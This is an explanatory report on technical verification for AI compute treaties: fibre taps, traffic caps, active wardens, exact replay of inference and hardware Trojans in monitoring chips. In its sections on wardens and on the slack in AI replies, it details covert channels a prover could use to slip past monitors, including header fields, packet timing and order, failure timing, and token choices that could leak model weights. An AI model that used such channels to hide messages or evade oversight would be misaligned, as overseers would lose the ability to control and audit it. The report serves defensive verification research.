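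Inside the building, traffic is much heavier and delays matter more, so Cankaya prefers passive taps. These add almost no delay but take some of the light, and every fibre link can lose only a limited amount. Corning already sells passive tap modules for 400-gigabit links, and Crook and Carpenter's *Monitoring 400Gb/s transceivers using EDGE™ TAP modules* discusses how they stay within that limit. Cankaya calculates that the long-range fibre between pods can usually spare 5% or 10% of its light. The cheaper short-range fibre inside many pods can spare 5% at most, and only if the cables run directly from machine to machine. Even a small loss would increase failures across a large fleet, because some links already receive much weaker light than others, as measurements from Meta's data centres show. The copied light is also faint, so taps on the newest, fastest links would probably need amplifiers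 to read it.

Storage taps would show whether a machine had loaded an undeclared model, but not whether someone was secretly making extra use of a declared one. Taps between accelerators come closer to the computation. In Cankaya's example, one pod exchanges about 205 terabits a second with other pods, which is too much to store. He would put a splitter on each of the 256 fibres and use an optical switch to connect one at a time, at random, to a recorder. This would capture about 0.01% of the traffic. If a secret training run sent 30,000 tensors across those fibres, and each had an independent 0.01% chance of capture, the recorder would have about a 95% chance of capturing at least one.

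These samples may need different treatment from edge traffic, because rerunning a computation can change the last digits of a tensor, and then its hash no longer matches. Cankaya suggests that the taps could store the sampled tensors themselves. The taps would then hold some of the prover's secrets, unlike taps that keep only hashes.

### Copper racks and encrypted links

Passive taps work only on light. Inside a rack, accelerators often communicate through copper cables, which are cheaper over a few metres, and a copper tap has to read the electrical signal and retransmit it. Cankaya considers having the maker of the rack's switch chips add an output that copies some of the traffic, or inserting signal boosters that do the same. Both options need a manufacturer's cooperation, and he expects at least a year of preparation before production could start. Current boosters add about 60 nanoseconds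 of delay at each step, which is significant on links this fast.

The blind spot is growing as racks get larger. Cankaya warns that Nvidia's planned NVL576 system could train a model at the early-2026 frontier inside a single rack. Google's pods use fibre, but their optics leave almost no light to spare for taps. A pod can hold more than 9,000 accelerators, so a frontier training run could finish inside one without sending traffic through a tap between pods. In both cases, the training itself would leave no direct record, and the verifier would have to rely on traffic at the edge and in the storage network. The cheater would still need to bring in training data and move the finished model out.

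Encryption is easier to deal with, except in one case. Traffic from the internet is usually decrypted before it reaches the tap. If links inside the data centre are also encrypted, the tap can hash the encrypted data, and the prover can store the session keys and later decrypt the traffic for auditors.

The exception is the trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that hides its data and keys even from the computer's owner. If the keys exist only there and the chip then deletes them, the prover cannot decrypt its own records. The parties could ban such encryption on tapped links or let an active tap decrypt and re-encrypt the traffic, which would be more complex. As of April 2026, Cankaya regarded this encryption as mainly a problem for Nvidia's future products, since most accelerator networks did not encrypt their traffic. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter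 lie detector* reports that about 40 people at a workshop in Berkeley discussed a possible clash between taps and the encryption that the strictest security level for AI companies would require.

### What taps would cost, and which parts are scarce

The estimate that edge taps would cost 0.01% as much as the data centre starts from a pod of 256 accelerators, which would send out about 0.77 gigabits of chatbot replies a second. At that rate, a site with 200,000 accelerators would send about 600 gigabits a second. Cankaya multiplies this by 100 to allow for other traffic. Handling that much would take 150 FPGAs at $5,000 each and 300 transceivers, which convert between light and electricity, at $450 each, for a total of $885,000. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Colossus 1, a data centre of about that size, cost $9.3 billion.

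This figure leaves out guards, installation and, most importantly, disks. Storing 100 times as much traffic in the format assumed earlier would cost about €2.25 billion a year for 100,000 accelerators, around half the price of the data centre. The prover could avoid much of this cost by compressing the traffic or by not storing second copies of files it already has. Even so, heavy traffic would make storage a problem for the prover long before it made the taps expensive.

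The estimated cost of tapping the internal network depends largely on what is already installed. Sampling the links between pods would take about $25,000 of parts for a pod worth $12 million, or 0.2%. The higher estimate is 1.5%, and most of the difference comes from replacing short-range optics with parts that can spare some light for the tap.

A worldwide rollout would need few parts for the edge but a great many for the internal networks. Cankaya says he bases his global totals on 15 million H100-equivalents, his figure for the current world stock, but the totals actually match the 100 million he expects by 2027. Applying his parts list per pod to both figures gives these requirements:

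| Part | For 15 million | For 100 million | Supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical switches for sampling | about 59,000 | about 390,000 | about 10,000 made in 2023; over 50,000 a year forecast by 2029 |
| Transceivers, if every site needs new ones | about 38 million | 250 million | about 71 million of the faster types forecast for 2026 |
| FPGAs | 230,000–410,000 | 1.6–2.7 million | no public count; probably low millions a year |

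Even the smaller rollout would use more than a year's forecast output of optical switches, and AI companies already compete for both switches and transceivers, though splitters are plentiful. Cankaya therefore proposes installing edge taps first, then storage taps over some months or a year, and taps between accelerators over several years. During those years, the verifier would have the least evidence about training, because training depends most on the internal network.

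### From stock exchanges to test benches

Similar equipment already works elsewhere. The German stock exchange, Deutsche Börse, uses 60 FPGA-based devices from Arista to copy and timestamp traffic at its Frankfurt site, partly because European rules require precise records of trades. The German firm Infodas makes an FPGA-based network card approved for German, EU and NATO networks up to the SECRET level. The manufacturer configures the chip in a secure facility after fabrication, which makes it harder for anyone to plant a flaw in advance.

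These systems show that the electronics are fast and reliable enough, but they are much weaker evidence that a tap would work inside a rival's data centre. Cankaya argues that they show taps working among parties who distrust one another. But the exchange installs the taps on its own network, in a building that the traders it watches do not control, and a classified network has one owner who trusts the card.

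Tests aimed at AI treaties have begun. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) lists two prototypes with physical taps, one by Ulyssean in 2025 and one by Amodo in 2026. Amodo has also published detailed measurements of how fast a server with a 32-core processor could hash traffic as it arrived from another machine over a 400-gigabit link.

None of the hashing methods kept up when packets were 512 bytes or smaller. All but one kept up at 1,500 bytes, and all of them did at 9,000 bytes. Amodo also tried a data processing unit, a network card with its own processors, which would take up much less space. The card's built-in encryption engine reached only about 162 gigabits a second because each packet had to pass through the card's memory twice.

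Chatbot replies in the format assumed earlier are about 200 bytes long, in the range where the server fell behind. However, a typical edge fibre carries 100 gigabits a second, a quarter of the speed Amodo tested. Using a full server for each link might be acceptable for a few edge fibres, but not for the 10,000 or more internal links that some schemes would monitor.

The choice of hash is a more serious problem. The two fastest methods, SipHash and AES-GMAC, use a secret key. Amodo sees this as an advantage, because only the verifier's device could produce a valid result. But in the design of Cankaya and colleagues, the prover recomputes every hash to check that the tap is not leaking secrets, so it would need the key too. Anyone with the AES-GMAC key can easily construct two messages with the same result, so the record would no longer bind the prover. BLAKE3, the only method in the live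 test that needs no key, was the one that failed at 1,500 bytes.

FPGAs may solve the speed problem, but Amodo has not yet tested one. Cankaya calculates from published results that twelve hashing circuits could process 410 gigabits a second using about 13% of a $4,000 chip, and that reading headers would use another 5–10%. Nobody has reported a test of these parts working together in a treaty tap. Amodo considers it even more important to settle which bytes to hash and how the prover can reproduce them exactly.

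Amodo is also building a pilot that combines taps with replay on a rack of Nvidia H200 accelerators, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. *Fides*, an open-source software testbed for a packet-hashing tap, cites Amodo's review of 17 engineering tasks that the approach requires. Four were active, six had not started and seven were not on track.

### Limiting traffic instead of recording it

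A simpler approach is to limit how much data accelerators can exchange, without inspecting its contents. Training a large model across many machines requires them to share very large updates at every step. Machines running inference, the work of answering users' questions, mostly exchange short messages with the outside world, so a low enough limit should severely slow training while leaving inference almost unaffected.

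Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on two machines with two A100 accelerators each. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the machines, while text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes a second. Image generation, the heaviest inference task, peaked at about 700 kilobytes a second, below their proposed limit of 1 megabyte a second. Loading a model exceeded the limit, so a real system would need an exception for it.

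Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tried to evade the limit with DiLoCo, a training method in which machines work separately and share updates only occasionally, here every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the monitor still detected each exchange as a spike of 150 to 200 megabytes a second. A more careful cheater could spread the exchanges out. The second alarm goes off at 2 gigabytes an hour, and at that rate 100 gigabytes would take 50 hours, a delay a cheater might well accept for a model this small. The monitor was also software on the prover's own machines, and they acknowledge that the prover could easily fake its reports.

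Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes a stricter version in hardware. Each pod would have just enough memory to run today's largest models, and a device on its outside link would cap traffic at 1 gigabit a second in each direction. A router would send each request to a random pod, making it hard for pods to pass partial results to one another. Lucid estimates that secretly training a model ten times larger than today's would then take at least 350 times as much computing. A run that would otherwise take three months on about 32,000 accelerators would need about 11 million to finish in the same time. An AI research tool produced the analysis behind this estimate, and Lucid has not yet built the system or tested it against attacks. Raising the cap to 10 gigabits a second would reduce the multiple to about 35.

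Such limits avoid several of the difficulties of taps. The prover stores no traffic, auditors rerun nothing, and no confidential data enters an auditing environment. Encryption does not matter, because the device only counts bytes. But AI developers would have to move web searches, code execution and other tools out of the pods, which Lucid expects to be the greatest burden on them.

A limit also enforces far fewer rules. It cannot distinguish an approved model from a forbidden one, or a harmless request from a dangerous one, and it does little to prevent training that fits inside a single pod. Sarbakysh and Moskvin add that reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practising tasks, consists largely of inference and might stay under the limit. Lucid Computing presents its design as a first phase that states could deploy quickly to stop the training of larger models, before adding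 taps and replay.

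## Active wardens and the traffic they clean

A tap that hashes payloads commits the prover to the content of each message, but not to the packet's headers, the time it leaves or its place in the queue, each of which can carry information. A prover whose accelerators had secretly computed an answer could hide the answer in these details while sending honest replies to its customers. An active warden's job is to remove this hidden information before forwarding the packet.

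### What an audit of payloads misses

Auditors can check a payload by replaying the computation behind it, but nobody could check why many header fields have the values they do. For example, when a computer opens a connection under TCP, the protocol behind most data centre traffic, it picks a random number from which to start counting bytes. Hashing the headers as well would prove which number it picked, but not whether the number was random or part of a message.

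Traffic can also leak information outside the bits of its packets. Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* lists the exact timing of packets and physical properties of the light, such as its polarisation, that an ordinary receiver ignores. For timing, it cites a maximum leak rate of 81,913 bits a second on a 1-gigabit link with full-size packets.

Header fields can carry comparable amounts of hidden data. Cankaya and colleagues note that a computer opening a connection typically chooses among 28,232 port numbers, so each choice can carry almost 15 bits. At 1,000 connections a second, that is about 15 kilobits a second, or 160 megabytes a day. Cankaya wants to keep hidden channels below the kilobit-per-second range, so either leak would exceed his limit many times over.

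### From censored letters to firewalls

The warden gets its name from a puzzle that the cryptographer Simmons published in 1983. Two prisoners plan an escape in letters that a warden reads. If he sees anything encrypted, he will put them in solitary confinement, so they have to hide the plan in innocent text. Anderson and Petitcolas (1998), in *On The Limits of Steganography*, explain that Simmons had a real case in mind. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to put sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report the number of missiles but not their location. Each side had to know whether the other's equipment could secretly transmit more than that. The work was classified, and Simmons used the puzzle to interest academics in it.

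A passive warden only reads the letters, while an active one changes them. Anderson and Petitcolas mention postal censors who deleted the X's from lovers' letters and moved the hands of watches in shipments. To disrupt a possible code, one censor changed "father is dead" in a telegram to "father is deceased", and the puzzled recipient wired back "is father dead or deceased?" Anderson and Petitcolas did something similar to music by deleting or duplicating one sound sample in 500. This was enough to disrupt typical schemes for hiding copyright marks, and neither they nor their colleagues could hear the difference.

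For nearly two decades, nobody published a working active warden for computer networks. *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens* (Fisk et al., 2003) studied one that would run unattended inside a firewall. It concentrated on network protocols because a protocol defines what each field means, whereas people can disagree about which changes to a picture matter. It defined minimal requisite fidelity as a level of accuracy low enough to destroy hidden messages but still acceptable to users. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes wardens built on the same principle. They process all traffic, because a defence that waits to detect an attack may act after the damage is done.

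### NetWarden's speed and its limits

*NetWarden* (Xing, Kang and Chen, 2020) builds a warden into a commercial network switch. The switch's hardware can perform simple operations on every packet at full speed, so it cleans the headers by setting unneeded fields to fixed values and replacing the starting numbers of TCP connections. It also measures the gaps between packets and compares them with the gaps in traffic known to be innocent. If a connection looks suspicious, ordinary processors run a fuller statistical test. If the connection fails, a separate server holds back its packets and releases them in bursts, which destroys any pattern in their timing.

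Holding packets back slows a connection, because a TCP sender waits for acknowledgements before it sends more. NetWarden compensates by acknowledging packets on the receiver's behalf and keeping copies in case some get lost. In one test, the delays alone cut the average sending rate by 25%, but early acknowledgements kept it close to that of an undefended connection.

In tests by Xing and colleagues, the switch handled 99.98 gigabits a second on each 100-gigabit port, added 3 to 101 nanoseconds of delay, and could track up to 200,000 connections. They also measured how well it cleaned the traffic.

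| Where information can hide | Capacity without a warden | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Packet identification number | 16 bits per packet | none |
| Starting number of a TCP connection | 32 bits per connection | none |
| Acknowledgement number | 11 bits per packet | none |
| Receive window (how much data a computer will accept) | 16 bits per packet | 2 bits per packet |
| Gaps between packets | receiver decodes up to almost 100% of bits | about 50%, no better than guessing |

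The receive window tells the sender how much free memory the receiver has, so a warden can round it but cannot replace it with a random number. Rounding leaves two bits per packet, which at millions of packets a second would still be a large leak for a treaty.

NetWarden also depends on assumptions that would not hold under a treaty. It protects a company from an intruder, so the company trusts the warden and supplies the sample of innocent traffic. Under a treaty, the prover generates all the traffic, including any sample, and could put hidden patterns in the sample so that the warden treats them as normal. Even without that advantage, detection is unreliable. Li and Song (2026), in *Evaluating and mitigating network covert channels in diverse traffic contexts*, found that existing detectors are not robust across different kinds of traffic, and that some flag too many innocent connections.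 Cankaya and colleagues would therefore have their warden clean every packet at this stage instead of trying to detect hidden messages.

The warden still depends on its designers to anticipate where data could be hidden. Litzinger, Keller and Caviglione (2025), in *Optimization of Warden Network Functions for Mitigating Network Covert Channels*, point out that each countermeasure is closely tied to one way of hiding data, which makes general defences hard to design. A warden that rewrites a list of known fields will miss any field not on it. Rebuilding each header from the few values the connection needs would be safer.

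### Rewriting headers so that replies still arrive

Cankaya and colleagues call their combination of warden and hashing tap the Secure Gateway Device. The two parts can work in either order, because the warden doesn't change anything the tap hashes.

Some fields are easy to clean, such as padding, which has no content and can be set to zero. Other fields must be unpredictable, because outsiders who could guess the starting number of a TCP connection, for example, could insert data into the connection or take it over. The warden replaces these values with fresh random numbers and must keep a record of what it changed.

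Suppose a customer's computer sends a request from port 5000. The warden changes this to a random port, say 41,822, and records both numbers in a table. The server sends its reply to port 41,822. The warden looks up the entry and restores port 5000, so the reply reaches the right program on the customer's computer. The warden also checks that the server replies from the port the customer contacted, since the server could otherwise send information through its choice of port too.

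TCP takes more work because the numbers in all later packets count up from the starting number. If a computer starts at 1,000 and the warden substitutes 7,300, the warden has to add 6,300 to the number on each later packet from that computer and subtract 6,300 from each acknowledgement that comes back. The warden keeps separate tables for connections opened from outside and from inside because it has to replace a different party's starting number in each case.

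Each TCP connection takes about 200 bytes of memory, so a table the size of NetWarden's, which holds 200,000 connections, would fill only 40 megabytes. Cankaya and colleagues expect a data centre's outside links to need far fewer connections than that at once, but this may be optimistic. Their example site produces 200 million tokens a second, so if each reply streams at 100 tokens a second, two million replies are in progress at once. With one connection per reply, the table would need ten times NetWarden's capacity. The gateway could bundle many replies into one connection. Cankaya and colleagues also suggest splitting the work among many smaller wardens, perhaps one for each pod, though that would mean more devices to guard and inspect.

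### Random numbers that neither side controls

Whoever supplied the warden's random numbers could hide messages in them. A coin-flip protocol solves this by having both parties contribute. In the design of Cankaya and colleagues, each party installs its own number-generating device, and the two devices go through four steps:

1. Each device picks a random number and keeps it secret.
2. Each sends the other a hash commitment to its number.
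3. Once both commitments have arrived, each reveals its number, and the other checks it against the hash.
4. Both combine the two numbers with XOR, an operation that compares them bit by bit and gives 0 where the bits match and 1 where they differ.

With four-bit numbers, one round might look like this:

| | Bits |
|---|---|
| Prover's number | 1011 |
| Verifier's number | 0110 |
| Result (XOR) | 1101 |

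To make the result 0000, the prover would have to pick the same number as the verifier, 0110, but it must commit to its choice before it sees the verifier's. If the verifier picks at random, all 16 results are equally likely whatever the prover chooses. The same holds with the roles reversed, so one honest party is enough to make the result random.

Commitments to short numbers would be open to the same dictionary attack as hashes of single tokens, because a fast chip could hash every possible 32-bit starting number in a fraction of a second. Each device therefore has to commit to a long list of numbers at once or mix extra random data into the hash.

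The protocol also gives a small advantage to the party that reveals last, which learns the result first and can refuse to continue if it dislikes the numbers. But each refusal is visible and discards the whole list, so forcing even four particular bits would take about 15 refusals on average. A limit on refusals would make this tactic useless.

The devices prepare the numbers in bulk, and the warden uses them strictly in order, without delaying packets. Both devices watch the cleaned traffic through glass splitters to confirm that the warden used the right number each time. This means they know each number before the warden uses it, and neither device must pass it on. Cankaya warns that a verifier who could predict the numbers could break into the prover's connections, while a prover who could predict them might communicate secretly with its own machines.

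The same protocol could supply encryption keys. If the data centre encrypts its internal links and the prover chooses the keys freely, the keys themselves could carry information.

### Packets on a fixed schedule

To clean up timing, the warden collects packets for, for example, 10 milliseconds and then sends them out at the link's full speed. On a 100-gigabit link, 10 milliseconds of traffic fills 125 megabytes of memory. Chatbot users would hardly notice the delay, but large file transfers might slow down more, as they did in NetWarden's test without early acknowledgements. The warden also receives the light and generates a new signal, which erases any message in the polarisation or wavelength.

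Collecting packets removes the gaps between them, but their number can still vary. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a 10-millisecond window on a 100-gigabit link holds up to 625,000 packets of 200 bytes. By choosing how many to send, a sender can encode about 19 bits per window, or 1.9 kilobits a second at 100 windows a second.

The order of packets is a much bigger problem. A prover controls every connection and can decide how their packets interleave, whereas research on hidden channels usually assumes that an attacker controls only one. Even with two connections, the order could carry almost one bit per packet, or about 60 megabits a second on a full 100-gigabit link with packets of this size. In Cankaya's own account, the device releases packets in their original order, which would leave this channel open.

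Cankaya and colleagues close it by giving each connection a fixed number of packets per window and sending the connections in a fixed order. A connection with too little to send would presumably have to add filler, because gaps in its traffic would otherwise carry information. The prover can then signal only by opening and closing connections. Cankaya and colleagues expect this to carry much less information, but give no figure.

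### What cleaning leaves behind

A prover can also send information through the timing of failures. If a reply breaks off halfway, the verifier cannot easily tell whether a machine crashed or someone cut the reply off there on purpose. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the capacity of this channel from the training of Meta's Llama 3, in which 16,384 accelerators had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. That is about one failure per 50,000 accelerator-hours, so a site with 200,000 accelerators would have about 96 a day. If a reply can break off after any of 8,000 tokens, each failure carries at most 13 bits. The total is about 1 kilobit a day, or roughly 150 characters of text.

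This estimate leaves out the information a prover could send by choosing which reply fails. A site of this size might answer 17 billion requests a day, so each choice could carry another 34 bits, raising the total to about 4.5 kilobits a day. That is still very little data, but more than enough for a yes-or-no answer. The failure rate is also uncertain, because it comes from training rather than from answering users and does not cover dropped connections or ordinary software errors. If those are common, a prover could hide more failures among them. Cankaya and colleagues suggest screening the records for suspicious failure rates and, if necessary, having the warden break off some replies at random.

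The payloads contain free details too. The standard wrapper around each token includes an identifier and a time, and other messages might report an accelerator's temperature. A replay cannot reproduce these values. Cankaya and colleagues leave them to the agreement's rules, which would have to limit how much of this data may leave the site. Auditors could check compliance easily because the data is part of the hashed record.

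Incoming traffic is a larger gap because the warden cleans its headers but not the prompts, which can contain any text. The prover could therefore send instructions for a secret computation into the data centre. Cankaya suggests that future wardens might reword prompts or add faint noise to images, much as Anderson and Petitcolas did with sound, but this could make the service worse for honest users.

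### The slack in AI replies

Of the remaining channels that Cankaya and colleagues estimate, the text of the replies is by far the largest. This channel exists because computers round numbers, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. For example, a machine that keeps only three significant digits rounds 1,004 to 1,000, so if it adds 4 to 1,000 twice, it still gets 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,010. Accelerators add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many requests they process together.

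These differences are tiny, but they sometimes change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the reply can then change completely. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times, produced 80 different replies, although the model was set to pick the most likely token every time. If auditors accept such differences as honest, a prover can encode a message in its choices among the acceptable tokens.

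*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) measures how much data a prover can still hide in a model's replies. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software then picks one using random numbers generated from a seed. The verifier uses the same seed, feeds the finished reply back into the model and works out which token the model should have picked at each position. It can check all positions in one pass, which is several times faster than generating the reply again. The prover can hide one bit at a position where rounding noise could plausibly explain two different tokens, and nothing where it could explain only one.

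Most token positions allow only one token. Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens matched exactly and the others usually had only two or three alternatives. Rinberg and colleagues tested four models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they limited hidden information to less than 0.5% of what an unchecked reply could carry. A token from that model's vocabulary can carry about 17 bits, so the limit is a little under 0.1 bits per token.

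Cankaya and colleagues apply this figure to a large data centre running at full capacity:

200,000 accelerators × 2,000 tokens a second = 400 million tokens a second

400 million tokens a second × 0.1 bits per token = 40 megabits a second

At that rate, a one-terabyte model would leave the building in about 2.3 days. In this worst case, the prover uses every reply to leak data. If it used only one reply in a thousand, the channel would still carry 40 kilobits a second, well above Cankaya's target.

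Rinberg and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion from the same measurement. They wanted to stop a hacker from stealing a company's model, and calculated that their check would lengthen a theft from about one day to more than 200 days. The conclusions differ mostly because of the volume of traffic. At 400 million tokens a second, unchecked traffic could carry a terabyte in about 20 minutes, so even a leak slowed by a factor of 200 would take only about three days.

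Their false-alarm rate is also unclear. It is below 1 in 100 in the abstract but 1 in 10,000 in the list of contributions, the figure Cankaya and colleagues use. If the rate applies to single tokens, an honest reply of 500 tokens would trigger at least one alarm about 5% of the time at 1 in 10,000 and over 99% of the time at 1 in 100. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (October 2026) addresses the same threat with statistical tests that remain valid however often someone checks the accumulating evidence.

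The seeds need protection as well. A prover that could choose its own seeds could try many and send whichever honest-looking reply suited it. The coin-flip protocol could supply the seeds instead.

### Replay that matches to the last bit

If auditors could replay a computation exactly, including every rounding error, they would not need to accept any differences, and a single wrong token would expose the prover. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that most of the apparent randomness comes from missing information. He ran unmodified software on rented Nvidia accelerators and got identical results whenever he kept the conditions the same, even on different cards of the same type. The exceptions were a few compressed models whose software added numbers in whatever order the parallel calculations finished.

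According to Cankaya, the prover would have to record five things:

- the type of accelerator
- the exact model weights
- how it divided the model among accelerators
- the software versions, including any custom code
- how many requests it processed together (the batch size) at each step

Only the batch size changes constantly, and recording it adds one number per step. Systems that mix reading prompts with writing replies would also have to record the length and type of each request in the batch.

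The auditors could then use the same type of accelerator or imitate it in software. Cankaya wrote an emulator that runs on ordinary processors and reproduces the rounding of Nvidia chips. He tested it on Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters. In one of the model's two main types of calculation, it matched every intermediate value on four kinds of accelerator. In the other, it matched all 71 million values he compared on an A100. He also reproduced a complete pass through the model on an A100, for inputs of 32 and 250 tokens. The emulator failed on very short inputs on the newer H100, where Nvidia's software sometimes switches to a proprietary method. In one step of a 100-token test, 38% of the values differed.

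Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) provide independent support in *Hawkeye*. They reproduced matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a model's computation, without error on three generations of Nvidia chips. Their method covers this operation in both training and inference, but a full replay also has to reproduce the other operations.

Exact replay can also expose hidden work. If the prover secretly adds its own requests to a batch, the batch size changes, which often changes the rounding errors in the replies to the other requests. Auditors need the right hardware or an emulator to see this. When Cankaya replayed A100 results on an H100, he could still detect a different compression format, but he could not distinguish the effect of batch size from the differences between the chips.

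Software that gives the same result whatever the batch size presents a treaty with an awkward tradeoff, because it makes replay easier but removes the trace that hidden requests would leave. The Chinese company DeepSeek uses such software for its large model DeepSeek-V4, which shows that determinism is possible at scale. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require software whose results depend on the batch size.

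### What the audits would cost

Cankaya estimates the computation needed to check 50 batches of 64 requests each day for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. At 6,000 tokens per request, the arithmetic would occupy about three large server processors. Checking 500 batches of much longer requests would take about 460 processors at the same level of use. Cankaya's figure is 275 because he assumes the processors run at their theoretical peak. He expects emulation to multiply these numbers by at least ten. Even several thousand processors would be affordable next to a fleet of 200,000 accelerators.

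The detection rate of such an audit is less certain. Cankaya counts 50 batches of 64 requests as 3,200 independent checks, which would give a 96% chance of catching a prover that misreports 0.1% of its requests. If the prover instead falsified every request in 0.1% of its batches, the audit would amount to only 50 independent checks, with about a 5% chance of catching it. Auditors would do better to check a few requests from each of many batches, which is possible as long as the prover has recorded the batch sizes.

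Most frontier models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their parts. Cankaya got repeatable results from several of them, but his emulator does not cover them yet, and it does not cover training or chips from other makers. Training uses more operations whose order can vary, although developers can replace them with predictable ones. Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical checks to remain necessary wherever services mix chips and software. They found that accepting results from two types of accelerator made small changes to a model's settings harder to detect.

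A mathematical proof could replace the replay. *Sable* (November 2026) describes a system that proves a language model's computation correct to the last bit. The system took 106 seconds to prove 64 layers of a model over 4,096 tokens, or about 39 tokens a second. This is much too slow to prove every reply but could be fast enough to prove a sample of them.

Cankaya and colleagues also consider letting the warden pick the tokens. The accelerators would send it the scores of about 50 candidates, and it would add enough noise to mask the rounding errors before choosing one. They estimate this would delay each token by only a few microseconds. But sending the scores would take 400 kilobytes a second per accelerator, or 640 gigabits a second for a site with 200,000 of them, about as much as all the chatbot replies such a site sends out. The warden would also become part of the AI service and would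 handle data that reveals more about the model than its replies do.

### A simulation at 39 megabits a second

The cleaning stage of the Secure Gateway Device exists only as a simulation, which Cankaya and colleagues wrote in Python. It processed about 39 megabits a second, roughly 1/2,500 of what a single 100-gigabit fibre carries. As of mid-2026, nobody had implemented the warden on an FPGA.

The simulation's speed gives little indication of what hardware could do. Cankaya and colleagues point to NetWarden's 100-gigabit ports and to a Google system in which one ordinary server handles 37 gigabits a second. NetWarden is good evidence that a switch can clean headers at full speed, but weaker evidence that a device could keep the fixed schedule, because it delayed only suspicious connections and did so on a separate server. That server lost packets above 4.5 gigabits a second, mainly because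 of its packet-capture software. The Secure Gateway Device would have to delay every packet, sort packets into a fixed order and keep each connection at a constant rate. An FPGA with enough memory could probably do this, but neither project has tested it.

Cankaya and colleagues think a small demonstration would need only one AI server, one FPGA-based device and one verification server. They expect it to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, because the parts would add comparatively little.

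## Where the chips come from and whether they can be trusted

A tap or warden is only as reliable as its chips, which pass through many hands before they reach a data centre. Someone along the way could insert a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to a circuit that adds or removes a function or makes the chip less reliable. If the prover's agents put one in the verifier's tap, the tap could pass every laboratory test and later, on a secret signal, sign hashes of traffic that never existed. The prover, in turn, fears that the verifier's chips might collect its data.

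*Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) reported that nobody had yet found a hardware Trojan in a real product and that all known examples came from academic research. This is only weak evidence that real products are free of Trojans, because a well-made one would go undetected.

### From the design file to the spare part

Most firms that design chips have no factory. They send a layout file to a foundry, which uses it to make masks (the stencils for printing the circuit) and then the chips. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, places the main risk of Trojans (malicious changes to a circuit) in design and manufacturing. During design, Becker and colleagues worry about circuit blocks bought from other firms, disloyal employees and hackers. Once the layout goes to the foundry, a single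 person with access to the files may be able to insert a Trojan, according to *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026). That person could swap a few parts of the layout, and the foundry's normal process would build the altered version. Someone could also exchange the finished chip for a copy during shipping.

In his working paper, Cankaya acknowledges that a full monitoring design must secure every step of a device's life, but he leaves the details for later. If the verifier supplies a tap for the prover's data centre, the two sides would need roughly the following.

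| Stage | What the verifier needs | What the prover needs | Possible controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | No weakness hidden in bought-in blocks or design software | No functions beyond the agreed ones | A very small design that both sides can read |
| Fabrication | Chips that match the design | No extra circuits for storing or sending data | The verifier's own foundry; laboratory checks of random chips |
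| Packaging and assembly | No exchanged or added parts | No hidden radio or memory | Assembly in the verifier's country; extra units for the prover to take apart |
| Transport | Arrival of the same units that left the factory | Arrival of the same model it took apart | Unbroken custody; random choice of units on arrival |
| Installation | Connection to the right fibre, with no way around the tap | No access to anything else | Joint installation teams |
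| Repair | Spares as trustworthy as the originals | No stolen data in units that leave | A guarded stock of spares; destruction of memory on site |

The prover controls the power and cooling, so it could make a tap fail whenever it wanted the verifier to install a spare. If the spares had been kept in the prover's storeroom for a year, the prover would have had that long to alter or copy them. The verifier would therefore have to guard spares as closely as working taps and pick each replacement at random.

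The verifier would want the broken unit back to check for tampering, but the prover would not want a device that had handled its unencrypted traffic to leave the building. The two sides could examine it on site, or destroy its memory chips together and then send the rest to a laboratory, though destroying the chips might also destroy evidence of tampering.

### Why testing cannot clear a chip

Factories test chips by feeding them inputs and comparing the outputs with the expected ones. This catches manufacturing defects but not a Trojan that waits for a trigger. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit number, a tester that tries a billion numbers a second would need about 585 years to try them all.

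Another approach is to measure a chip's power use or timing and compare the results with those from a chip known to be clean, but Becker and colleagues ask where anyone would get the clean chip. *COVERT* (2026) finds that existing detection methods need a clean reference, access to the design, or changes to the design that make checking easier. Buyers of off-the-shelf chips have none of these. A verifier that designs its own tap has access to the design and can change it, which is a good reason to design one. It still has to establish both that the chip matches the design and that the design has no backdoor, because, as Baker and colleagues point out, the first doesn't guarantee the second.

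Designers can also try to lay out a chip so that it has no room for a Trojan. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, 23 designers in four teams hardened layouts for a 7-nanometre process, and three attackers tried to insert Trojans. Even highly optimised layouts still had some weaknesses that the attackers could exploit.

### A Trojan with no extra parts

Most proposed Trojans add or rearrange circuitry, which an inspector with a microscope might notice. Becker and colleagues looked for one that would leave the visible layout unchanged. Chipmakers add traces of other elements, called dopants, to silicon so that some regions carry current as negative charges and others as positive ones. Swapping the type of dopant in a few places can fix a transistor circuit's output at 1, whatever its input, without changing the wires or the shapes of the components.

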